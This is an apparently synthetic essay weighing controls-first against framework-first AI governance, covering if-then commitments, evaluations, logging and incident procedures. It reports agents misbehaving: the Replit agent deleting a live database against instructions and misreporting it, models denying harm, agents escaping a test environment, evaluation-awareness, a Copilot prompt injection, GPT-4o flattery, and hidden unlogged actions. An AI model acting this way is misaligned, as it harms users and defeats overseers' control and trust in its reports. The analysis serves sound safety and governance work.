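# Whether AI governance can be built one control at a time

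## The case for adding controls one at a time

Before the question arose for AI, philosophers and students of government spent much of the twentieth century arguing over whether to reform a society by design or through a series of small repairs. The controls-first view, which holds that governance can grow by adding one safeguard at a time and learning from each, takes most of its reasoning from those who favored small repairs.

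### Small repairs and muddling through

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper contrasted "piecemeal" social engineering, which reforms one institution at a time, with "utopian" engineering, which rebuilds a whole society from a blueprint. Popper's piecemeal engineer may also have grand ideals, but works by making small adjustments and continually improving on them, "carefully comparing the results expected with the results achieved" (quoted in Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy*).

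Popper had two main reasons. First, if a government changes forty things at once and the outcome is bad, nobody can learn which change was to blame. Second, a failure in one institution does limited damage, and the government can fix it. Popper's examples included health insurance and arbitration courts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* connects the proposal to critical rationalism, Popper's name for the habit of exposing ideas to criticism as natural scientists do. On this account, a policy is a guess that someone has to test. This approach doesn't require a forecast. Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, opens a chapter on piecemeal engineering with Popper's advice to stop "posing as prophets" and look out for mistakes instead.

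The political scientist Charles Lindblom reached a similar conclusion by watching how officials work. Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, imagines an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. An administrator following the textbook method would list every relevant value in order of importance (full employment, reasonable profits, the safety of small savings, no stock market crash) and work out how much of each is worth giving up for the others. The administrator would then draw up all possible policies, including abolishing prices and markets, compare them, and pick the one that scored highest.

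Nobody does this, and Lindblom thought nobody could, because officials and social scientists do not understand society well enough to predict what a large change will do. Citizens also disagree about values, and even a single official cannot say in the abstract how much unemployment a point of inflation is worth, only which of two actual policies looks better. The University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a teaching summary, contrasts the comprehensive or "root" method, in which people clarify their values before analyzing policies, with the "branch" method, in which they do both at once.

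Lindblom called the branch method "successive limited comparisons." The administrator picks one main goal, such as stable prices, keeps one or two others in mind, and ignores the rest for now. The administrator then compares a few policies that differ only slightly from the current one, adopts one, watches what happens, and starts over. People with different values can prefer the same small change, so Lindblom used agreement on the policy itself as the working test of whether it was good.

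Lindblom gave four reasons why an official who proceeds in small steps can avoid disaster. The official can learn from past steps what similar steps are likely to do. Small steps don't require predictions beyond anyone's knowledge. Each new step tests the prediction behind the previous one. And the official can usually repair an error quickly. *DoD should control R&D programs incrementally, not through lifecycle controls predicted up-front* (2020), from the US defense procurement blog Acquisition Talk, quotes these reasons at length and uses them to argue against the Pentagon's practice of estimating a weapon program's costs over its whole life before starting it, which requires officials to predict technologies, threats, user preferences and even the economy many years ahead.

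In "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through" (1979), Lindblom argued that a rapid series of small steps can change policy more than a big reform once in a generation. He was answering critics who said that small steps lead to small change. He also accepted that analysts should sometimes think beyond the next step, provided they chose their simplifications deliberately and did not pretend their analysis was complete.

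Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism: Dead yet Flourishing*, assesses two parts of Lindblom's theory separately. Lindblom's attack on comprehensive analysis has grown stronger since 1959, with better evidence both on the limits of individual minds and on how conflicting preferences shape policy. The case for incrementalism as an alternative is more mixed. Even if nobody can write a complete framework for AI, that alone doesn't show that adding controls one at a time will work. Yehezkel Dror raised a related objection in 1964, that small steps suit only fairly stable conditions.

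In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but nobody understands its harmful effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, firms and users have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended favoring decisions that people can easily correct later and keeping alternatives open.

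Supporters of adding controls one at a time can cite Collingridge, since an evaluation or a reporting rule is easier to correct than a whole regulatory system. But his dilemma is an argument for acting early rather than for acting small. If AI gets harder to steer over time, controls planned for year five will meet more resistance than those added in year one.

### Risk management as a first draft

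Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, makes the argument about AI specifically. Mature industries assess a short list of risks. US nuclear regulators put numbers on accidents that would damage a reactor core and release radioactivity, and drug regulators generally ask for studies of health effects chosen in advance. AI has no such list, and even one risk would be hard to assess. For example, a proper assessment of whether AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons would need to establish which stages of production it can help with, for which weapons and which kinds of people, how much it helps, how to recognize a model that can do so, and what would stop someone from coaxing the help out of the model or stealing it. Karnofsky was writing about systems that did not yet exist, so there were no cases or statistics to study, and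 good answers might come only after dangerous systems had arrived.

Other industries took decades to develop mature risk management. Karnofsky thinks that people who want to stop AI development until risk management catches up underestimate how long that would take, as do people who want regulation to wait until then.

AI companies can instead develop controls the way software companies develop products, by releasing early and iterating. Karnofsky compares the first company safety policies to a minimum viable product, a version just good enough to use and learn from. The companies also presented their policies as provisional. Google DeepMind called its framework exploratory, OpenAI labeled its own "Beta", and Anthropic expected that it would almost certainly have to correct course. Karnofsky agrees with critics that these documents were vague, but argues that the realistic alternative in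 2024 was to hold off on risk management altogether, because nobody had a rigorous version to offer. Critics would therefore do better to ask how often a company revises its policy, and whether it lists its open questions and eventually settles them. The early record was weak by that standard. Karnofsky counted few public revisions by December 2024, and many companies had not published a policy at all.

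Karnofsky also concedes that the approach fits governments badly. A company can rewrite its policy whenever it likes. A legislature has to fight a new political battle over every amendment, possibly with a weaker coalition than last time, and an agency is hard to abolish once it exists. So Karnofsky suggests forms of law that leave room for learning:

- laws that push companies to publish risk practices with certain broad features, such as outside audits, and leave the details to the companies
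- public institutes that can hire experts and issue advice but have few powers at first, with more or fewer to follow depending on the credibility they earn
- laws that shape which lawsuits people can bring over actual or imminent harm, and leave the judgment of each case to the courts

This concession weakens the incremental argument more than it may seem to, because quick repair was one of Lindblom's four protections. If legislators cannot repair a law quickly, the argument works best for voluntary company policies, and Karnofsky does not think those will be enough.

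Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and, through the marriage, has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI. These are two of the three companies whose policies the article uses as examples. A standard that is lenient on rigor and mainly requires revision suits them. The argument's merits do not depend on who makes it, but his financial interest is a reason to examine more closely the claim that the only alternative was to do nothing.

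### Commitments that wait for a trigger

Three months earlier, the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, had published Karnofsky's primer on one kind of control, the if-then commitment. The developer commits that if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that it will delay deployment or further development if they are not ready. Karnofsky had helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and had been privately encouraging companies to adopt it.

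Karnofsky's worked example shows how much detail a single control needs. Its trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is a model able to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. In the notes, this person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, and the coaching would have to give them a substantial chance of success, for instance above 10 percent. If a model can do this, the developer may deploy it only if a determined person would reliably fail to get the help, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer that can do neither should not deploy the model or even keep it.

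These commitments are politically appealing because people can sign them without agreeing on when dangerous models will arrive. People who expect such models soon can sign because they expect the safeguards to follow soon, while those who expect them in fifty years, or never, can sign because they expect to pay for little beyond some testing. This meets Lindblom's test of a good policy, since people agree on the rule while disagreeing about nearly all the beliefs behind it. A commitment also gives evaluation designers something definite to measure and specifies which safeguards a company must have ready and by when.

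In September 2024 Karnofsky judged that even the best models seemed far from the tripwire. By May 2025 Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them under a similar rule in its own policy. This supports the method because a company wrote down a condition, tested for it, and acted before anyone had proved the danger, although the company was judging its own model.

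The episode also fits poorly with the timetable in the Carnegie Endowment primer. Karnofsky's example sequence ran from voluntary commitments, through formal standards and outside audits, to regulation based on whatever had proved practical. Regulation was possible after "two or so years" at the earliest, but the capability became a real concern in eight months. Karnofsky had warned that if progress was fast enough, one should not assume the commitments would be ready for it.

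The primer acknowledges other limits. Commercial pressure will probably overwhelm voluntary promises in the long run, so developers should eventually face stricter rules than they would write for themselves. A careful company may also lose ground to a careless one, so early commitments could include an escape clause that applies if a rival that has made no commitments gets close to building a more capable system. If-then commitments also suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, for which noticing and reacting may be the best anyone can do.

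### Rules that produce evidence

The case for public rules is that they can help with noticing and reacting. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most capable AI models, and asked three academic and policy leaders for advice. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), takes no position on any bill. It starts from what an international panel of 96 experts had called the "evidence dilemma": rules based on thin evidence may turn out useless or unnecessary, while waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, except that here the evidence might arrive suddenly.

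They recommend starting with rules that produce evidence: public disclosure by developers, legal protection for outside researchers and whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harmful events after deployment. Developers could disclose much more. A 2024 index of major developers' openness gave them an average of 34 percent on training data, 31 percent on what they do to reduce risks, and 15 percent on what happens once people use their models.

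The argument for event reporting is the most fully worked out. Regulators usually have to name a harm before they can regulate it. With a reporting system, they can define an event broadly, for example by damage to life, property or finances, and learn about causes that nobody had thought of. The burden on companies comes mainly when something goes wrong. Bommasani and colleagues would begin with a small, tightly defined set of harms, because systems that collected reports of everything have received too many useless ones to find the useful ones easily. They would then widen the criteria after regular reviews of the reports. Developers would have to report events, and users could choose to.

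California's legislature has amended the state's data breach notification law several times, widening the information it covers as new threats appeared. This is a fair counterexample to the worry that laws cannot be revised repeatedly, though it helped that each amendment widened a duty companies already had. In 2025, the state also passed SB 53, which includes incident reporting by frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Building codes are a similar example on a larger scale. They became strict and detailed through a great deal of trial and error, and they have not stopped people from building houses.

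Bommasani and colleagues also supply some of the best evidence against relying on small steps. Researchers were warning about the security of networked computers by 1976. In 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, infected 5 to 10 percent of machines on the internet within a day. Prosecutors convicted the student, but policymakers kept responding to individual incidents and left the underlying design alone. By the time the internet was a commercial network, fixing its foundations was no longer practical. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that early choices tend to become hard to reverse, and that without clear rules, courts deal with new technologies in a reactive and piecemeal way. They also present their recommendations as a package. They therefore side with the controls-first camp on evidence, but only partly on other questions.

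They declare no financial interests, but they note that some of them also wrote the federal advisory committee recommendation that their case for event reporting builds on. The two documents should therefore not count as independent support.

### The argument in steps

Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Nobody can yet write the full set of rules that AI will need, because much of the knowledge behind such rules does not exist. (Empirical.)
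2. That knowledge will take years to arrive, and developers will go on deploying systems in the meantime. (Empirical.)
3. Running a control, even a crude one, produces knowledge faster than studying the problem without one. (Empirical.)
4. The people who can change the control will see that knowledge and act on it. (Empirical.)
5. Controls adopted separately add up, so that each new one covers something the others missed and leaves them working. (Empirical.)
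6. A mistake in one control does less damage than a mistake in a whole framework, and people can repair it sooner. (Empirical, though it sounds true by definition.)
7. When people cannot foresee the consequences of what they do, they should prefer steps that they can correct. (A value judgment.)

Therefore governments and companies should add controls now, one at a time, and revise each as they learn.

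The value judgment is hard to object to, so the case depends almost entirely on its factual claims, which are unevenly supported. Lindblom's critique and Karnofsky's weapons example make a good case that the knowledge is missing. Anthropic's experience gives some support to the idea that people learn from running a control, since the company loosened parts of its policy after trying to implement it, although a skeptic might say it learned only which promises were inconvenient. Writers in this literature mostly assume that separate controls add up to a working system, and almost none argue for it. The claim that mistakes in a single control do little damage fails for any harm that cannot be undone. If the only control keeping a terrorist from obtaining a pathogen is badly designed, the control's small size does not limit the damage.

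A more basic objection to the premise about seeing and acting on results is that many AI harms are hard to see. Lindblom's administrator can observe inflation because statistics offices publish prices every month, but many AI harms leave no comparable record. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) applies Lindblom to AI policy in US states and adds a condition that he could mostly take for granted, that the people who decide must have some way to learn of the consequences. Often they have none. Someone who loses a public benefit can appeal, but a person who does not know that AI was involved has little reason to bring it up, so the agency never learns that its system made the mistake. A criminal who gets useful help from a chatbot will not report it either. Even tests before release can mislead, since models can often detect when they are being evaluated. Without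 visible results, policymakers who rely on successive comparison have to guess whether each step worked.

Defenders of the controls-first view can reply that this is why logging and reporting should come first. A log records what a system did even if no one noticed at the time, and a reporting rule requires people to tell someone with the power to respond. This is a good reply, and it changes the view somewhat by making the order of the controls matter. A company that starts by training its model to refuse dangerous requests but keeps no records will not find out how often the refusals fail.

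Reporting still depends on someone noticing a problem and choosing to report it. Bommasani and colleagues cite low compliance even with mandatory systems for reporting bad reactions to medicines, where doctors are looking for the problem and patients can feel it. They suggest safe harbors and other incentives for those who report. Some harms are too large to learn about from reports after the fact. For these, the if-then approach uses test results instead, and the developer acts on what a model can do in an evaluation before anyone has done it in the world. Learning by small steps therefore depends, for those harms, on how good the evaluations are.

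## How evaluations, logs and incident procedures make the next deployment safer

Before people use a system, a company evaluates it to learn what it is likely to do. The company then logs what the system does in use. If that differs from what the evaluation predicted badly enough to hurt someone, staff follow an incident procedure to stop the damage and fix the cause.

An accident in July 2025 helps show how evaluations, logs and incident procedures fit together. A coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of the company SaaStr. (An agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to use, such as a command line or a mailbox, and acts on the results.) The user had announced a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. Nobody had attacked the agent, and it later misreported what it had done. *Replication of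 Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt this accident and many others as tests that anyone can run on a new model.

### Evaluations

An evaluation starts with choosing a hazard to test for. Under the EU's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI models, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories list the large-scale risks a model could pose, using what they know about similar models, past incidents and near misses. They then write scenarios for each risk.

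Such lists can leave out whole kinds of failure. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 publicly disclosed events and compared them with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for agents. In every InjecAgent test, an attacker plants instructions for the agent to find, but 92 of the real events were failures with no attacker, like Replit's. In Wang and colleagues' collection, 62 of the 72 incidents that did harm outside a test also had no attacker. People report the accidents they find striking, so neither collection shows how often agents fail. But a company whose agent passed every InjecAgent test would still not know whether the agent might delete a customer's database.

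The next step is to build a task. The most natural way to test whether a model helps people do dangerous scientific work is to watch people try the work with its help. The UK government's AI Security Institute has run several such studies and calls them slow and expensive. Like many others, it also uses automated question sets, which are much cheaper to run. Their results are harder to interpret because a model that can answer questions about laboratory protocols may not be useful to someone working in a laboratory.

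For agents, the task is usually a simulated workplace. In the Replit test, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search function. The project's documentation mentions that the test version and the live version share one database, and the test setup recreates a table in that database. An agent that fixes the bug and then runs the tests to check its work, as a careful programmer would, wipes 1,206 live records. (The simulation needs walls of its own, since in July 2026 agents in an OpenAI evaluation got out of theirs and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.)

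Wang and colleagues also built a matched control, a copy of the project that differs only in that its tests use a temporary database. Running the same model on both versions gives an estimate of how much harm the hazard causes:

effect of the hazard = P(harm with the hazard) − P(harm without it)

Current models wiped the live records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs. Without the control runs, nobody could tell whether the shared database caused the deletions or whether these models sometimes delete records anyway. A program checks the database for harm because the agents' own accounts are unreliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, left out or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful runs.

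A test can also understate what a model can do. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual methods: better prompts, tools such as a command line, picking the best of many attempts, or having several copies of the model criticize one another. The gains can match those from using five to twenty times more computing power in training. A company that asks its model a few plain questions may therefore be testing something much weaker than what a determined user will have after release.

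Companies do not always say how hard they try to draw out a model's capabilities during tests, which is called elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 50 percent on this point. The company promised in-depth tests with elicitation for any model that preliminary tests could not clear, but it did not explain why its efforts would match those of a real attacker.

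To test for accidents like Replit's, the tester should copy the product as customers will run it, because what matters is how the system behaves in ordinary use. When Wang and colleagues ran the Replit scenario three times in each of two commercial coding products, the agents asked for permission because of the code freeze and deleted nothing.

The company then needs a threshold, a test result that will change what it does. Signatories of the Code of Practice define measurable levels of capability for each risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They add a safety margin in case their tests understated what the model can do, the model improves later, or people get around the safeguards.

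A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Wang and colleagues calculate that a model that does no harm in 15 runs could still have a true harm rate of about 20 percent, and after 30 clean runs the rate could still be 11 percent. A fault that occurs in one run out of a hundred has a 74 percent chance of not appearing in 30 runs, but it would appear about ten thousand times in a million uses.

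Finally, the result has to affect the release. Under the code, signatories go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. If not, they hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards, and assess it again. Before release they also send the EU's AI Office a report that gives their reasons for proceeding and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. Somebody needs records to watch for those conditions after release.

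### Logs

A good log entry lets a stranger work out what happened and why. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what investigators need to know about an agent's inputs, outputs and tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) and *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) add detail on permissions. Together they come to roughly this:

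| What the entry holds | What an investigator uses it for |
|---|---|
| Version of the model and of the software around it | Rerunning the same system, and checking whether a recent update caused the fault |
| Instructions from the developer and the user, and any outside text the agent read | Telling a misunderstood request from an instruction that an attacker planted |
| Each tool call, with its inputs and outputs | Seeing what the agent did and what it had seen beforehand |
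| Permissions in force, and who approved them | Deciding whether the agent exceeded its authority or had too much of it |
| Time | Putting entries from several logs in order |
| Responsible user | Knowing who delegated the task and whom to contact |

Permissions are easy to record badly. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, imagine a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent emails a file to a press address after a user clicks "confirm" in the chat window. The agent's log contains the click, which shows only that someone using that account confirmed something. The firm's policy requires a separate authorization server to hold an approval for that recipient and file, and the server has none.

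Logs make faults much easier to find. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked three AI models to work out what fault a coding agent had been dealing with. Given only the final code, each model named the fault in at most 17 percent of runs, but with the record of the run, they named it in 74 to 91 percent.

Keeping records longer helps investigators, since a 30-day log is no help with a fault discovered after two months, but it reduces privacy and raises storage costs. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation needs them, or if the agent has risky powers such as access to a user's money. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it found a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store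 nothing.

The EU AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The duty in *Article 12* to build logging into those systems starts in December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. The article describes the purpose of the logs in general terms and lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd.

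People will never read most log entries. Software can compare an agent's actions with its usual pattern and flag the unusual ones for staff to review. Sharing logs with outside investigators is harder because they contain personal data and trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a redacted version in the incident report and keeping the complete log for investigators who ask for it.

Hash chains are the usual way to reveal tampering with a log. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and changing the data changes the code. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who edits entry 40 breaks the link to entry 41. A person who controls the whole log could still recompute every hash from the start. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that therefore lets operators store the latest hash outside the log. The system can also erase old personal data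 without breaking the chain, because it computes the hashes from a digest of the content rather than the content itself. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a small overhead for this protection, about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, or half a gigabyte for a million events.

A hash chain cannot show that a log's entries are true or that none are missing. The harness, the software that runs the agent and passes its commands to the tools, normally writes the log. Dai and colleagues made one harness leave a reply out of the log in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in another 14, and the hash chain passed verification all 28 times. Even without tampering, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left tool calls out of its log in 19 of 28 runs.

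Altered records can be detected by comparing them with a second record, kept outside the harness, of everything that passed between the harness and the model. This comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. Careful reading was less reliable. Twenty human annotators, voting in groups of three, spotted 37 percent of the altered records and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the clean ones.

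Zhao and colleagues give a short proof that some independent record is necessary. Suppose an agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In a second case, it also sends a third email without approval and leaves it out of the log. The logs are identical, signatures included, so nobody can tell the two cases apart from the log alone. A mail gateway run by another team would have a record of the third email. Yet in all 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited, only the harness wrote to the log. EU law doesn't require more. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that Article 12 doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering, and Zhao and colleagues note that it doesn't specify who should write the records.

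### Incident procedures

An incident procedure starts with detection, through a user's complaint, an outside researcher's report or a monitor's alarm. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a governance scheme for agents by three IBM employees, proposes separate monitoring programs, so that detection does not depend on what the agent reports about itself.

Containment comes next, and it should not wait for a diagnosis. Khan and colleagues describe increasingly severe responses, from slowing down a tool to pausing the agent, cutting it off from sensitive data and, in the worst case, shutting it down permanently. A hospital's agent might still be allowed to summarize the charts a doctor has authorized but not to open new ones. They also propose that companies commit to response times, such as halting an attempt to open forbidden patient records within 200 milliseconds, 99.9 percent of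 the time. Khan and colleagues have not yet tested these design targets.

The company then has to report the incident. Under the EU code, the deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists a five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach. Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company that doesn't look for incidents will rarely miss one. This may be why the European Commission, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, considers it essential that providers track relevant information before any incident occurs.

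Finding the cause of an incident takes the most work. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into faults in the system (its training data, say), faults in its surroundings (a malicious web page, or too many permissions), and errors in how the agent handled the task. One incident can involve all three. In 2025 researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but outsiders can't tell from the public account whether the model failed to recognize that the instructions came from a stranger, or recognized this and obeyed anyway. To find out, and to judge whether the fix was adequate, Ezell and colleagues would need the email, the model's written reasoning and the history of changes to the software.

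A developer may be unsure what caused a problem in its own model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The company concluded that several changes that "had looked beneficial individually" might have caused the problem together.

The obvious fix for a failure often works poorly. Wang and colleagues tested different fixes on the scenarios in which five current models failed most. When they repeated the rule in the user's message, harm still occurred in 67 to 80 percent of runs. Following each tool output with a warning that named the hazard and its consequence (for example, that the tests drop the production database) cut harm to 1 run in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The warning also helped the other four models, but harm still occurred in up to 62 percent of their runs. With a neutral note of the same length, harm occurred in 83 to 98 percent of runs, so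 the content of the warning mattered.

Checks outside the model can do better. In one scenario, a tool changes after the user has approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 runs when the user approved the tool's name, and in none of 16 when the approval was for a hash of the tool's description and the software checked that hash at every call.

Someone then has to check the correction, and rerunning the original failure isn't enough. With limits built into the tools, such as lists of permitted addresses, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did harm in only 5 of 144 runs. Wang and colleagues then rewrote some of the scenarios to get around the limits, and it did harm in 30 of 69. A correction can also prevent harm by keeping the agent from doing its job. Asking a simulated user to confirm risky actions eliminated harm, but GPT-5.6-luna then finished 7 of 27 tasks, compared with 94 of 234 without a defense. A later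 update may also undo the correction. *AgentLens* (2026) describes a system that guards against this by running its tests every night or every week and comparing the current version with a fixed older one.

### From one failure to the next test

The three controls form a loop. A log lets investigators reconstruct an incident, the reconstruction becomes a new test, and the next model has to pass that test before release.

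Wang and colleagues show that developers can already turn incident reports into tests for new models at low cost. Their AI agents built 108 tests from 253 reports, for about $3.28 per test. Current models repeated the reported harm in about half of the tests. Using older or weaker models, or revising the test, raised the share to 89 percent. Running the whole set on a new model costs between 54 cents and $47, so any developer can afford to do it before every release.

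The results would help in deciding whether to release a model. Five current models made the reported mistakes in 18 to 33 percent of runs, against at most 1 percent in the controls. A sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, was tested on 63 of the scenarios and did harm in 12 percent of runs, while the other five ranged from 15 to 35 percent on the same scenarios. It did not fail in five scenarios where at least four of the others had. So a newer model can be safer in situations that led to past incidents, though the comparison doesn't show whether its developer learned from those incidents or simply built a better model.

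Incidents tended to be harder to turn into tests when records were missing. Wang and colleagues worked from news stories, company statements and security advisories, without access to the companies' logs. In 11 cases, a report left out a product detail that the test needed. Of the 12 incidents that no model reproduced, seven involved agents that deleted things or ran cloud servers. In those seven, the reports gave the harmful command but little of what led up to it. A log with the fields above would hold the kind of facts that were missing.

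Each control is still useful on its own. An evaluation can stop a bad release, but only if someone thought of the hazard, and the company won't learn what the evaluation missed. An incident procedure can limit the damage and warn others even if nobody finds the cause, though the same failure may return in the next version. A log doesn't prevent anything by itself, but someone might use it later if the company hasn't deleted it.

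This suggests an order of adoption:

1. Before the first release, test for hazards that must not happen even once, and make sure that someone can stop the system.
2. From the first day of use, keep logs, with a second record outside the agent's control for its most consequential actions, and name a person with the time and authority to investigate.
3. Turn each incident and near miss into a test.
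4. Make those tests a condition of the next release.

Logging comes early because a company can add a test at any time but can't go back and log events it didn't record. The investigator belongs in the same step as the logs.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Let u be the number of hazards still unfixed when a company releases a model. Let d be the share of them that it finds and fixes before the next release, and g the number of new hazards that slip past the tests each time. Then

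u(next) = (1 − d)u + g

Suppose the company starts with six unfixed hazards and fixes half of them between releases, so u = 6 and d = 0.5. What happens next depends on g:

| New hazards each time (g) | 1st release | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 | 7.75 | 8 |

To find the long-run level, look for a value of u that no longer changes from one release to the next. Call it U. Then U = (1 − d)U + g, so dU = g and

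U = g/d

Subtracting U from both sides of the original formula gives u(next) − U = (1 − d)(u − U). So if d is above zero, the distance from the long-run level, U, shrinks by the same proportion each time. With d = 0.5 the distance halves, so the values in the first row of the table are 4, 2, 1 and then 0.5 above the final level of 2.

The next deployment is safer than the last only if the company fixes more hazards than it lets in, that is, if du is greater than g. In the bottom row the company runs all three controls, fixes half of its known problems every time, and still gets worse. Better evaluations mainly lower g, while logs and incident procedures raise d. If each new model can do much more than the last, g may rise by itself, and then the same controls buy less safety every time. (The formula counts hazards one by one, and so ignores any single flaw that defeats several controls at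 once.)

To fix a hazard using its logs, the company has to record it, investigate it and repair it properly, so d is the product of the rates at which it does each. If it records 90 percent of hazards, investigates 70 percent of those and properly repairs 80 percent of what it investigates, then d = 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.5. If nobody investigates, d is zero, however good the logs are. With g = 1, the count then goes 6, 7, 8, 9 and keeps rising.

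In practice, d would probably stay above zero because customers complain and outsiders report problems. But if it fell to 0.1, the long-run level would be 10 instead of 2. A company in this position would gain a great deal from hiring an investigator and almost nothing from buying better logs.

Releasing models more often can also leave more hazards unfixed. If the company doubles its release rate and its staff work at the same pace, the share of hazards they fix between releases falls from 0.5 to about 0.29. If each release still adds one new hazard, the long-run number of unfixed hazards rises from 2 to 3.4.

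The model has at least two serious limits. The first is that it assumes a company can let any hazard happen and learn from it, which is false of irreversible harms. A company has to protect against those almost entirely by keeping the hazard out in the first place. It should therefore count these hazards separately from ones like deleted databases, because a drop in a combined total from six to two would look like progress even if one of the two was catastrophic.

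The other limit is that some hazards leave no trace in the logs. An agent may act through a channel that nobody records, or a chatbot may give bad advice that looks good and causes harm months later, somewhere else. Unless someone outside the company notices, d is zero for these hazards and they accumulate. Suppose every second release adds one hazard that leaves no trace, in addition to the visible hazards in the first row. After eight releases, the company's records show a fall from six hazards to about two, but there are four more that the company does not know about.

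## The case for a complete framework first

Supporters of a complete framework expect hidden failures to build up across whole systems of rules, as untraced hazards do inside a company. They argue that if governments add controls one at a time, in response to the latest accident or because an old statute makes it convenient, there will be systematic gaps. No control will cover some whole classes of systems or failures, and nobody will be responsible for finding them. They therefore want one set of rules that settles in advance which developers it covers, what those developers must do, who checks, who may stop a system, and how the rules change. Their arguments come from political science, economics, engineering and technology policy.

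### Three conditions for small steps

The political scientist Yehezkel Dror answered Lindblom in a 1964 article, "Muddling Through: 'Science' or Inertia?" Dror thought that small steps work only if the results of present policy are broadly satisfactory, the problems stay much the same over time, and so do the means of dealing with them. If the results are unsatisfactory, officials end up making small improvements to a policy they should abandon. If the problems or the means change much, officials can no longer use past experience to predict what the next step will do. Dror gave the example of an army that adjusts its plans a little after each war and ends up very well prepared to fight the previous one.

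Current US AI policy fails the first condition in the view of many people who make it or lobby over it. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs complaining that companies "write their own rules while their own models break out of test environments." In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and others in writing to the Senate to argue that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. Jacobs and the signers all want new laws, so they have reason to describe the present as badly as possible. But Dror's condition is partly about whether policymakers and the groups they depend on are satisfied, and their complaints are direct evidence on that point.

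The evidence on the second condition is mixed. Help with making weapons of mass destruction went from a remote prospect to a real concern in the eight months before Anthropic tightened its safeguards. A rule based on what chatbots could explain in 2024 would also have missed agents that delete databases. But current models repeated about half of the old accidents that Wang and colleagues recreated. Many of last year's problems remain, and controls built from past accidents would catch some of them.

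The means change quickly too, which both helps and hinders learning by small steps. AI agents can now build a new test for a few dollars, so this kind of learning is much cheaper than when Dror wrote. But models have become better at detecting tests, so a method that worked on an older model may give misleading results on a newer one.

Even if AI fails all three conditions, it doesn't follow that anyone should write a complete framework, because doing so would require predicting the same shifting problems and means further ahead. Dror did not think full rational analysis was possible either. He wanted policymakers to decide first whether a situation called for low-risk small steps or a bold departure, and to plan accordingly. His article is therefore a better argument for a large step than for a complete framework. Lindblom later answered that a rapid series of small steps can keep up with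 change. This is sound in principle, but, as Karnofsky concedes, legislatures find it hard to amend anything rapidly.

### Correcting one fault and leaving the others

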